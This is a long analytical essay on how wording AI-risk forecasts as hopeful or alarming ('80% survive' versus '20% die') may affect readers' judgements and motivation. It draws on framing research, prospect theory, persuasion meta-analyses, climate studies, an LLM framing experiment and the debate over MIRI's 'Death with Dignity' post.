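Experiments on equivalence framing compare two wordings of the same probability. A writer who replaces "25% chance of takeover" with "15% chance of an extremely good future" is reporting the probability of a different outcome, so the results don't directly apply. The new wording may not sound hopeful either, because 15% is a small number even when the outcome is described positively.

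Research on emphasis framing can't easily fill the gap. Brugman (2025) reports in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* that about nine in ten frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames. But about half of all frames in those experiments apply only to particular issues, such as the health risks of a medical policy, and a result about one issue may not hold for another.

Brugman also counts changes of scale as equivalence framing. A 20% risk of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 is the same as a risk of about 0.3% a year, if the risk is the same every year, but the yearly figure sounds much smaller.

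### Attributes, gambles and goals

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts experiments on gain and loss wording into three types. Attribute framing varies how one property of one thing is described, such as calling minced beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Risky-choice framing varies how a choice between options that differ in risk is described, usually a certain outcome and a gamble. Goal framing varies whether a message stresses what people gain by taking an action or what they lose by not taking it.

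A headline figure is closest to attribute framing, since it describes one property of the future without offering the reader a choice. It becomes part of a risky choice when a reader uses it to decide whether humanity should go ahead with advanced AI or hold back. Using the figure in an appeal for donations or votes is goal framing, which concerns whether people act.

The distinction matters because the effects of the three types differ in strength. *How positive and negative frames influence the decisions of persons* (Levin, Gaeth and colleagues, 2001) compared American and Australian samples. Attribute framing and risky-choice framing had strong and almost identical effects in both countries, while goal framing had a significant effect only among the Americans.

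### The disease and the surgery

The best-known experiment on risky choices is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by Tversky and fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted. One group of 152 students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

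Both groups had the same choice, because saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die. The gamble also leaves 200 survivors on average. Yet 72% of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. University teachers and physicians showed the same reversal.

Explaining the effect to people doesn't make it go away. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman describe showing people both versions of a problem and discussing the inconsistency with them. Many still wanted to take the safe option when the problem was about lives saved and to gamble when it was about lives lost, even though they also wanted their answers to be consistent.

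The surgery experiment is closer to an AI forecast, because neither of its options is safe. McNeil and colleagues, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died:

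| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery offers a better chance than radiation of living five years, but carries an immediate risk of death. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the people who read about survival preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The difference in wording affected the physicians as much as the patients.

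### How large the effects are

Later research has confirmed the effect on risky choices, though it is usually smaller than in the original disease experiment. Kühberger (2023) collects the main estimates in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*. Most use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, covering about 30,000 participants, found an average effect size (d) of 0.31. When he and Steiger repeated the analysis in 2018 and corrected for journals' tendency to publish only significant results, they got 0.52, with averages for different versions of the task ranging from 0.16 to 0.91. The Many Labs project, which repeated the disease experiment in many laboratories and counted every result, found 0.60. Kühberger equates a d of 0.60 with the difference between 36% and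 64% of people choosing an option.

The typical gap is about half the original 50 percentage points. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. The gap still averaged about 26 points when DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the stakes, the probability and the layout.

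Researchers have studied attribute framing less systematically. Kühberger knows of only one relevant meta-analysis. It covers food and separates what people think of a product from what they intend to do. The table compares the three types.

| Type of framing | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | Meta-analysis of 2018 | d = 0.52 |
| Risky choice | Many Labs | d = 0.60 |
| Risky choice | Over 100,000 people in 49 countries | 0.61 on a similar scale |
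| Attribute | Attitudes to food | d = 0.82 |
| Attribute | Intentions towards food | d = 0.05 |
| Goal | Persuasiveness of messages | d of about 0.10 |

If AI forecasts work like food labels, the choice between "80% survive" and "20% die" could strongly affect how people feel about the prospect but hardly affect what they plan to do. The comparison is doubtful, because people who dislike fatty beef can buy something else, while individuals can't opt out of how AI turns out. Tasting the beef also weakens or removes the label's effect, and people can't experience AI's outcome in advance. Readers who have never thought about AI risk have little but the description to go on, though the wording may have less effect on people who have argued about the subject for years, as it does on people who have tasted the beef.

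Whether to risk everybody's future is also a moral question. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments on gain and loss wording in moral judgements, with 49,564 participants, and found an effect size of d = 0.50 when each participant read only one version. There was some sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is prospect theory. It holds that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below some reference point, instead of judging the final state by itself. Each extra unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Their 1992 version, which Kühberger sets out, gives typical values for all this:

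v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

In the disease problem, saving 200 people has a value of about 106. Saving 600 has a value of about 278, so a one-in-three chance of it is worth only 93, and people should prefer the certain option. A loss of 400 has a value of about −439. A loss of 600 has a value of about −627, so a two-in-three chance of it comes to −418, and now the gamble is better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation takes at face value.)

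In the disease problem, people's preference reverses because the value curve flattens as losses grow. The 600th death adds less pain than the first, so people will risk more deaths for a chance of none. People often cite the problem as proof that losses weigh more than gains, but the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies the losses in both options and so can't affect the choice between them.

The extra weight people put on losses matters when a gamble could leave them either better or worse off than the reference point. A meta-analysis of over 600 estimates found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Suppose a reader takes today's world as the reference point and considers building an AI with an 80% chance of a great improvement and a 20% chance of disaster. If the reader weighed gains and losses equally, the gamble would be acceptable whenever the improvement was more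 than a quarter as large as the disaster. If losses count double, the improvement must be more than half as large.

The wording could change the reference point. Readers who see "20% chance that everyone dies" will probably start from humanity being alive and count death as a loss, while readers who see "80% chance that humanity survives" may start from the possibility of death and count survival as a gain. Prospect theory predicts that the same 20% risk will look worse with the first wording. But Tversky and Kahneman caution that the usual value curve may not apply to ruinous losses, and human extinction would be one. Their evidence comes from gambles for money and hypothetical epidemics that most of humanity would survive.

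Prospect theory also applies to conditional forecasts. In one of the 1981 experiments, people faced a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. They had to choose in advance whether, if it continued, they would get $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Another group chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which is the same decision, and only 42% chose the $30. The people in the two-stage game seem to have ignored the stage they couldn't affect and treated the $30 as certain. In the same way, "if we avoid takeover, this plan guarantees a good future" may sound like a guarantee, although someone who accepts Neyman's estimate of takeover risk should put the chance of a good future under the plan at 75%.

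Describing a measure as eliminating one danger also makes it more appealing. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people considered a vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. They liked it more when the researchers described it as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when they described it as effective in half of cases. An AI safeguard that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% would presumably appeal more if its promoters said that it eliminates one of two equally likely causes of catastrophe than if they said that it halves the risk.

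### What listeners infer from the wording

Prospect theory treats the reaction to wording as a quirk in how people value outcomes. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie think listeners may instead be drawing a sensible conclusion, because logically equivalent wordings can give them different evidence. Speakers tend to describe something by whichever property is higher than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full usually expected it to be emptier. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is more than one could have hoped for.

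Kühberger explains that, on this account, two wordings are fully equivalent only if the speaker picks between them at random, because otherwise the listener could learn something from the choice. Nobody picks the wording of an AI forecast at random. A researcher who says "there's a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" implies that 20% is alarmingly high and probably wants somebody to act on it. One who says "there's an 80% chance that we survive" implies that the outlook is better than others fear.

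The result depends on what the listener expected. People who have spent years reading estimates of doom above 90% may find "80% survive" cheering. Someone who has never imagined that AI could cause extinction may be shocked that anyone is estimating the chance of survival. Similarly, an airline that advertised a 99.9% chance of landing safely would lose passengers. Positive wording can therefore frighten people by making a danger seem normal enough to calculate, which prospect theory alone wouldn't predict.

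An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some readers that a coin flip decided whether they saw the survival figure or the death figure. The gap between responses to the two wordings should then shrink if information leakage causes it, because the choice of wording no longer reveals anything about the forecaster. Under prospect theory, the gap should persist if the readers still adopt different reference points.

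Kühberger's work suggests another cause, that the certain option in the disease problem is only half described. Its description mentions the 200 people saved but not the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes both possible results. The effect disappears when researchers complete the description of the certain option or delete half of the gamble's. A headline of "80% survive" similarly leaves out the other 20%.

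### Six language models and 198 students

People increasingly ask AI systems to explain risks or advise on them, and these systems can also be sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested people in late October 2026 and models in November 2026. They wrote four scenarios, each with 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. Each scenario offered a choice between keeping a third of the units for certain and taking a gamble that would keep all or none.

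Six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick) made a total of 11,519 choices. Every topic appeared in both gain and loss wording. When given only the scenario, all six models chose the certain option less often under loss wording. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini) to 79 (Llama).

In other runs, the models could first open two, three or four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost and the worst case. This reduced the gap in 17 of 18 comparisons. But only two of the 18 gaps had a margin of error entirely within 10 points of zero, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards (66 points) than with none (60). Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so some of the reduction may come from a general shift towards caution. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario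 worded "400 people will die for certain". The famous disease problem may have been in the models' training data, or the mention of deaths may have influenced their choices.

These are older models that answered without reasoning first. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models and found that the reasoning models were not sensitive to gain or loss wording. A study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) is more relevant to a headline figure. They gave seven models the same probability, worded as a gain or as a loss, and asked for advice on high-stakes questions. The type of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched cases, mostly between a definite answer and an uncertain one.

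The human results are harder to interpret. The 198 participants, all students at Penn State, could open up to four cards in each scenario. When they had opened none or one, they took the certain option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. There was no clear gap when they had opened more.

But each student saw each topic in only one wording. The outbreak and the fund were always worded as gains and came first, and the storm and the wildfire were always worded as losses and came last. The 19-point gap could therefore have arisen because students were more careful with lives and money than with equipment and trees, or because they got tired. They did open fewer cards in the later scenarios. Across all 792 decisions, regardless of how many cards were opened, the gap was about 11 points, but that figure also mixes the effects of wording,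 topic and order. The experiment is consistent with the older findings about people but adds little to them, and it can't show that reading more protects anyone from framing.

### An 80/20 forecast in both wordings

Suppose a forecaster thinks that building advanced AI would give humanity an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of extinction, and all of the forecaster's readers know that these are the only two possibilities. Half of the readers see "an 80% chance that humanity flourishes", and the other half see "a 20% chance that humanity dies out".

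Attribute framing is the best guide to how readers will judge the prospect. Those who saw the 80% should like it more. If the difference is as large as the overall average for food (d = 0.47, combining attitudes and intentions), the average reader in that group will feel more favourable than about 68% of the other group. Using the average for attitudes alone, that share would be 79%. Their emotions should differ too. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis with 5,772 participants, found that gain wording increased positive emotions (d = 0.31) and loss wording increased negative ones (d = 0.22).

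Whether people accept the gamble depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a slower path with less immediate danger and smaller benefits, the choice resembles choosing between surgery and radiation. Describing the outcomes in terms of death made surgery less popular by 26 points, so people who read the 20% figure should be less willing to go ahead with AI.

The prediction reverses if the alternative to the gamble is a certain loss. Suppose a policy would avoid the gamble but certainly kill 20% of humanity. When the choice is described in terms of survival, people choose between saving 80% of humanity for certain and an 80% chance of saving everybody, and we would expect most to choose the certain option. When it is described in terms of deaths, they choose between losing 20% for certain and a 20% chance of losing everybody. We would expect more people to gamble in this version, by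 perhaps 22 to 26 percentage points if the averages for disease-like problems apply. A later version of prospect theory predicts the opposite pattern when probabilities are low, but the 1999 meta-analysis did not find this.

No government faces that exact choice, but some arguments about AI have the same structure. People may say that slowing down condemns patients to die of diseases AI could cure, or that it means certain defeat by a rival country. A campaigner for caution who accepts that description of slowing down and talks only about deaths could make the gamble more attractive. The wording of the alternative may matter more than the wording of the forecast. When Kühberger and a colleague asked people to rate each option separately, framing changed their ratings of the certain option but had little effect on their ratings of the gamble.

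The forecaster could instead write "an 80% chance that humanity flourishes and a 20% chance that it dies out". Druckman tried a similar wording in the disease problem, with a sure option that read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger notes that it isn't clear whether people need to see both words or both numbers, but the forecaster's sentence has both. It also reveals less about the forecaster's attitude, though readers might still infer something from which half comes first. The evidence suggests that two groups who read the full sentence, each with the halves in a different order, would respond much more alike than two groups who each read only one of the figures, but it doesn't show how favourable their responses would be.

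Another remedy is for all forecasters to use the same format. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would choose consistently if they converted every problem into one standard form, such as survival rates, but that they don't do this on their own. If every forecaster reported the chance of catastrophe, readers could compare forecasts on equal terms, though they might still find all of them more frightening than the corresponding chances of survival.

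Neither remedy solves the problem of emphasis. Stating Neyman's probabilities of takeover and of no takeover would still leave out his probability of an extremely good future, so a writer has to report that as well.

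## Predicting how hopeful and alarming messages change motivation

Changing how people feel about a forecast doesn't necessarily change what they do. A hopeful headline would be useful only if it led more people to work on making AI go well, fund that work or support policies that help. In *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, Skoglund and elteerkers (2023) collect reasons to think hopeful messages could do this and reasons to doubt it. Skoglund's partner, who posts as elteerkers, runs the existential hope programme at the Foresight Institute. Both writers say this connection biases them, and they call the post a set of personal takes. Foresight uses "existential hope", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term, loosely to mean a view of the future that keeps its potential for good in mind.

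One argument for hopeful messages is that people will care more about protecting the future if they understand how good it could be. The evidence offered is that several early thinkers about existential risk, including Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and David Pearce, were transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry people beyond present human limits. Sandberg has said that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". But people fascinated by future technology may have been the first to think about its dangers because they were already thinking about the technology. The example also leaves out everyone who heard the same hopes and never worked on the risks.

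Hopeful messages might also reach people who are put off by talk of doom. Skoglund and elteerkers are thinking of technology optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the "effective accelerationists", who want faster technological progress and think people worried about existential risk ignore technology's benefits. Some optimists build technologies that could do great good or great harm, and persuading one of them to develop the protective uses first might achieve more than recruiting someone who was already cautious.

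The post's other motivational argument is that popular culture has many dystopias and few attractive futures, which may make people too pessimistic to act. But attractive futures are hard to describe. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, finds that utopias tend to seem dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because they describe one way of living, and alien because they differ so much from the present. A good-outcome probability avoids some of these problems because it needs only a standard for a good outcome, not a full picture of daily life. It also gives readers much less to become attached to. A commenter on the post said that Martin Luther King's speech began with a dream and not a nightmare, but King described his dream without giving its probability.

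### How hope could backfire

Skoglund and elteerkers list complacency among the dangers of hopeful messages. If a good future seems likely, acting now may seem less urgent. Alarm also appeals to self-interest, because an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today, while many benefits of a flourishing future would go to people born much later. Politicians mostly plan for the near term, so they may find the danger easier to act on. People who disagree about what makes a future good can still join a campaign for survival.

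Enthusiasm could do harm even if it motivates people. Someone excited by what AI could bring might help build it faster without enough care, which would make the good outcome less likely. Hopeful messages might also attract recruits who underestimate how hard the problems are. If progress stalls, people who joined expecting success may become disappointed and leave.

Utopian projects have a bad record too. The post quotes Carlsmith on failed communes, rationally but badly planned cities, and movements so sure they were building paradise that they crushed anyone in their way. This record is a stronger objection to a detailed blueprint than to a probability. A forecaster who gives an extremely good future a 15% chance is admitting a lot of doubt, which should discourage fanaticism but may also reduce the excitement that makes hopeful messages attractive to campaigners.

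Skoglund and elteerkers want people to discuss very good futures alongside the risks, but are unsure whether the field should spend more on this. Their arguments for and against hope are guesses about how people respond to messages. Psychologists have tested similar guesses on other topics for decades.

### Gain and loss appeals

The largest body of evidence is on goal framing, which compares messages about the benefits of taking an action with messages about the disadvantages of not taking it. An AI version might compare two appeals to fund safety research, "if we fund it, humanity is more likely to flourish" and "if we don't fund it, humanity is more likely to die out".

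O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined the results of 165 such comparisons, involving 50,780 people. Gain appeals did better by an average of r = 0.016, where r is a correlation from −1 to 1 and zero means no difference. If two equally large groups read the two appeals and half of all the readers agreed to act, an r of 0.016 would mean that 50.8% of the gain group and 49.2% of the loss group agreed. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.003 to 0.035, so the true average could be zero.

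An average near zero could result from large effects in opposite directions, so O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals. A prediction interval gives the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall, whereas a confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average across all studies. For gain and loss appeals, the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.149 to 0.180. In the example with two groups, the loss appeal could be ahead by 15 percentage points in the next campaign, or the gain appeal could be ahead by 18. A campaigner therefore can't count on repeating the result of one successful experiment.

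O'Keefe and Hoeken did the same for 29 other choices, using 1,149 studies in all. Several are relevant to AI forecasts:

| Choice of message | Average advantage (r) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive over negative political advertising | −0.010 | −0.423 to 0.406 |
| Gain over loss appeal | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Story over no story | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Strong over weak threat | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
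| Vivid over plain message | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Recommended action shown as more effective | 0.198 | −0.148 to 0.501 |
| Audience shown as more able to take the action | 0.199 | −0.138 to 0.495 |
| More evidence over less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

Alarming messages that describe a strong threat work slightly better on average than those that describe a weak one. Messages that present the recommended action as effective, or the audience as able to take it, have about twice that advantage. Vivid messages also have a modest average advantage, which gives some support to the idea that campaigners should describe the future in a compelling way. Of the choices in the table, only giving more evidence has a prediction interval entirely above zero, so a communicator can expect only that choice to help nearly every time.

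These averages measure the difference between two messages, so two appeals could each persuade many people and still have an r of zero. Publication bias may also have inflated the averages.

Matching the message to the audience does not seem to make its effect much easier to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 average effects under one specified condition, such as a type of audience, and at 214 under two conditions. The effects did not become much larger or more consistent. Even with two conditions, 99% of the prediction intervals included effects in both directions.

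### Prevention, detection and action

Health researchers have a more specific theory about when each kind of appeal should work. Getting a cancer test can feel risky because it may bring bad news. Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when thinking about losses, so loss appeals should be better at getting people tested. Using sunscreen feels safe, so gain appeals should be better at getting people to protect themselves.

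The results point in those directions, but the differences are small. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages*, combined 53 studies of messages about detecting disease, with 9,145 participants, and found that loss appeals were slightly more persuasive (r = 0.04). They had earlier found a similarly small advantage for gain appeals about prevention. Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007), in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*, replied that the approach was still promising because researchers were finding new ways to make messages more effective.

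A later meta-analysis gave them some support. Gallagher and Updegraff (2011), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, analysed 94 studies and separated attitudes and intentions from behaviour. Gain appeals led to more preventive behaviour than loss appeals (r = 0.083), especially for skin cancer prevention, quitting smoking and exercise. The choice of appeal made no clear difference to attitudes, intentions or whether people went for tests.

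If Gallagher and Updegraff are right, a gain appeal can change what people do without detectably changing what they say they will do, which makes it hard to predict behaviour from a survey. In the earlier experiments on attribute framing, food labels had a large effect on attitudes and almost none on intentions. A researcher who tests an AI headline only by asking readers how they feel could miss a useful effect or report one that never leads to action.

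Funding alignment research resembles preventing a disease, and testing a new model for dangerous abilities resembles getting a scan to detect one. If the analogy holds, hopeful appeals should work better for funding research and alarming ones for testing models. But the average effects are so small that the choice probably won't matter much in either case.

The comparison is also weak because people who stop smoking improve their own chances of good health by an amount doctors roughly know, whereas few readers can noticeably change the probability of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about which actions help. The findings on effective action are therefore especially relevant. Readers can't tell from "a 15% chance of an extremely good future" or "a 25% chance of takeover" whether they can affect the outcome. Christiano's pair of estimates, 15% for takeover but around 50% if nobody tried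 to prevent it, is more informative because it implies that prevention removes most of the danger.

### Climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because one person's action makes little difference and much of the harm lies in the future. Campaigners have also argued for years about whether messages of doom stop people from acting. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that funded tree planting.

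The most effective intervention depended on the outcome. Making climate change feel close to home increased belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. None of the interventions increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

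If AI messages work similarly, an alarming figure may spread further than a hopeful one without getting more people to do anything difficult. The wider reach could still be useful, because many people have never heard the arguments. But a campaigner who judged the figure by how often people shared it would overestimate its effect on action.

Hopeful messages can also weaken motivation. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Hornsey and Fielding found that optimistic messages about progress in reducing carbon emissions lowered people's sense of risk, and with it their motivation to help. This fits the worry that readers who are told a good outcome is likely will leave the work to others.

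The effect depends on the kind of optimism. News that emissions are under control suggests that the problem is getting smaller, and "an 80% chance that humanity survives AI" could have the same effect. Neyman's 15% chance of an extremely good future is less likely to, because it means he thinks humanity will probably miss something valuable. Writing a letter to a future generation prompts people to think about those who will live with the result, without assuring them that it will be good. Of the climate interventions described here, it is the closest to the emotional attachment to the future that Skoglund and elteerkers want.

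Most people have known about climate change for a long time, and many have taken a political side on it. Opinions about AI are newer and probably easier to change, so messages about AI could affect beliefs more than climate messages do. But people know some of the usual ways to reduce emissions, whereas someone who becomes worried about AI may have no idea what to do next, so they could be less likely to act on their beliefs.

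### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience immediately before and after it heard the case for alarm at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

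About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%.

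The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from ranges 20 points wide, so the median can move by 20 points when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
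|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.) The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern in the larger groups is more convincing, and it makes sense because someone who has already heard the arguments learns less from hearing them again. Forecasters can therefore expect a headline's effect to depend heavily on whether readers are new to the subject.

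Nothing in the results suggests that alarm made this audience give up. Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose risk estimates rose tended to become more confident in them. But people can agree that something should be a priority without acting on it, and Kestin and Soares didn't measure whether anyone later gave money, changed jobs or wrote to a politician. They asked the questions on the same evening, so the change could have faded within a week.

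The audience was also unusual, since its members had chosen to attend an event with a frightening title and nearly all of them already wanted action. By comparison, 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the same statement about priorities. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group who heard something else, and the speaker and the moderator reported the results.

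The event didn't include a hopeful talk for comparison, which is its main limitation as evidence about a good-outcome figure. It tested only an hour of argument and discussion about risk. Soares might have raised support for action just as much by spending the hour on how good the future could be and what stands in the way.

### Testing a good-outcome figure

A direct test would randomly assign people to read Neyman's 25% chance of takeover, his 15% chance of an extremely good future, or both. Half of each group would also read about something useful they could do. If this extra information affected motivation more than the choice of figure did, the result would match the pattern in the persuasion studies.

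The experiment should measure perceived risk, hope and support for policy separately, since one message can raise some of these and lower others. It should also let participants act at a real cost, for example by deciding how much of their payment to donate. The researchers could contact them again after a few months to ask what else they had done.

It would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two equal groups at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly

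n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where d is Cohen's measure of effect size. For small effects, d is about twice r. An effect as large as that of a strong threat (r = 0.10) would take about 390 people in each group. The average gain–loss difference of r = 0.016 would take about 15,000. A study with a few hundred participants that finds no difference between a hopeful and an alarming headline would therefore only rule out a fairly large one.

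The effect on recruitment needs a separate test. An organisation that runs an introductory course on AI safety could randomly show people a hopeful or an alarming advertisement and count how many apply, finish the course and are still working on the subject a year later. It could also ask applicants how they think society should handle dangerous technology. The results would show whether the hopeful advertisement attracts the technology optimists whom Skoglund and elteerkers want to reach, and whether those people become more careful or just more enthusiastic.

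### Death with dignity

People who already work on AI risk know the danger exists, but some of them think it is so great that their work can't make a difference. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky addressed them in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but he was serious about the despair and his proposed remedy.

Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He wrote that when the chance of survival is that low, doubling it only takes it from 0% to 0%, which nobody finds motivating. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary of the argument, describes three ways around this problem. People can change their psychology so that hopeless odds don't bother them, which is hard. They can change their beliefs and decide that survival is likely after all, which the summary calls hope. Or they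 can change their goal, as Yudkowsky did when he chose to aim for increasing the log odds of survival and called progress towards it "dignity".

Moorhouse and Attubato also use log odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), in their model of effort. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Suppose the chance of survival is one in a million. A project that doubles the odds raises the chance to two in a million, which still rounds to 0%. But 20 such projects would multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, bringing the chance of survival to 51%. The first few projects seem worthless when measured in percentage points, even though each adds one bit, as much as the last project does.

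Yudkowsky accepted that humanity would survive if people doubled its odds of survival enough times, but he told readers not to expect this. He wanted them to take pride in the effort, because they could make it even if humanity failed.

The measure can also help people who disagree about the danger. One reader of the post, who rejected most of its factual claims, gave the example of a breakthrough that lowers an optimist's estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's estimate falls by ten percentage points and the pessimist's by one, but in log odds both change by about one bit. The two can therefore agree on how much the breakthrough helped while still disagreeing about how likely humanity is to survive.

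Yudkowsky rejected hope as a remedy because it can distort people's plans. Someone who can't bear the likely outcome may assume that a convenient fact is true, reasoning that everyone is doomed otherwise, and then do the same when they meet another unpleasant fact. After three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also opposed telling the public comforting lies. If well-meaning people lied, he argued, nobody could rely on what they said, and they would find it harder to work together.

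This argument is relevant to a good-outcome probability, but it doesn't count against publishing one, because an honest estimate of 15% doesn't require anyone to believe something false. The danger comes when people choose the figure, or the plan behind it, because it makes them feel better.

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy is similarly blunt. MIRI says it chose its message and tone because it thinks they have the best chance of success, and it accepts that some people may dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term. It says its reputation for being direct remains intact in the meantime. Experiments with a single message can't test this judgement about long-term credibility.

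### Playing to your outs

Some readers found Yudkowsky's remedy more depressing than the problem, and one wrote that the post had brought them to tears. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed with maximising the log odds of survival but argued that the phrase "die with dignity" makes people think of terminally ill patients accepting death. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky had hurt their motivation by constantly saying that every plan would fail.

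Ladish preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (their "outs") and plays as if one of them will come, while knowing that defeat is likely. Ladish thought this described the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but with a more motivating attitude. He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was a bad phrase for him, but much less confident that his alternative would suit most people.

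Several readers objected that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, while people working on AI don't know what their outs are. Someone who wrongly believes that only one desperate plan can save humanity may carry it out and ruin better chances they hadn't noticed. Ladish replied that he was more worried about people failing to look for good plans at all. A critic answered that a message could push most readers in a good direction and still do net harm, because just a few people with a dangerous plan can cause great damage.

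Another reader suspected that people liked the new phrase because it was less depressing, and doubted that it directed them towards useful work. The same doubt applies to a hopeful headline. An experiment that measured only the hours people worked would not resolve this doubt, since people can work hard on a bad plan.

A defender of Yudkowsky's phrase argued that it can help people choose between plans. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't choose by asking which one makes survival more likely. They may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified, and so choose the better one.

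### Success without dignity

Karnofsky disagreed about the odds themselves. In *Success without dignity*, he argues that humanity has a nontrivial chance (more than about 10%) of avoiding AI takeover even if the fields working on the problem barely grow and make no surprising discoveries. Developers might happen to train AI systems that don't have dangerous ambitions, or simple precautions might be enough, such as using AI systems to look for flaws in one another. He expects society to handle the problem badly but thinks it could survive anyway.

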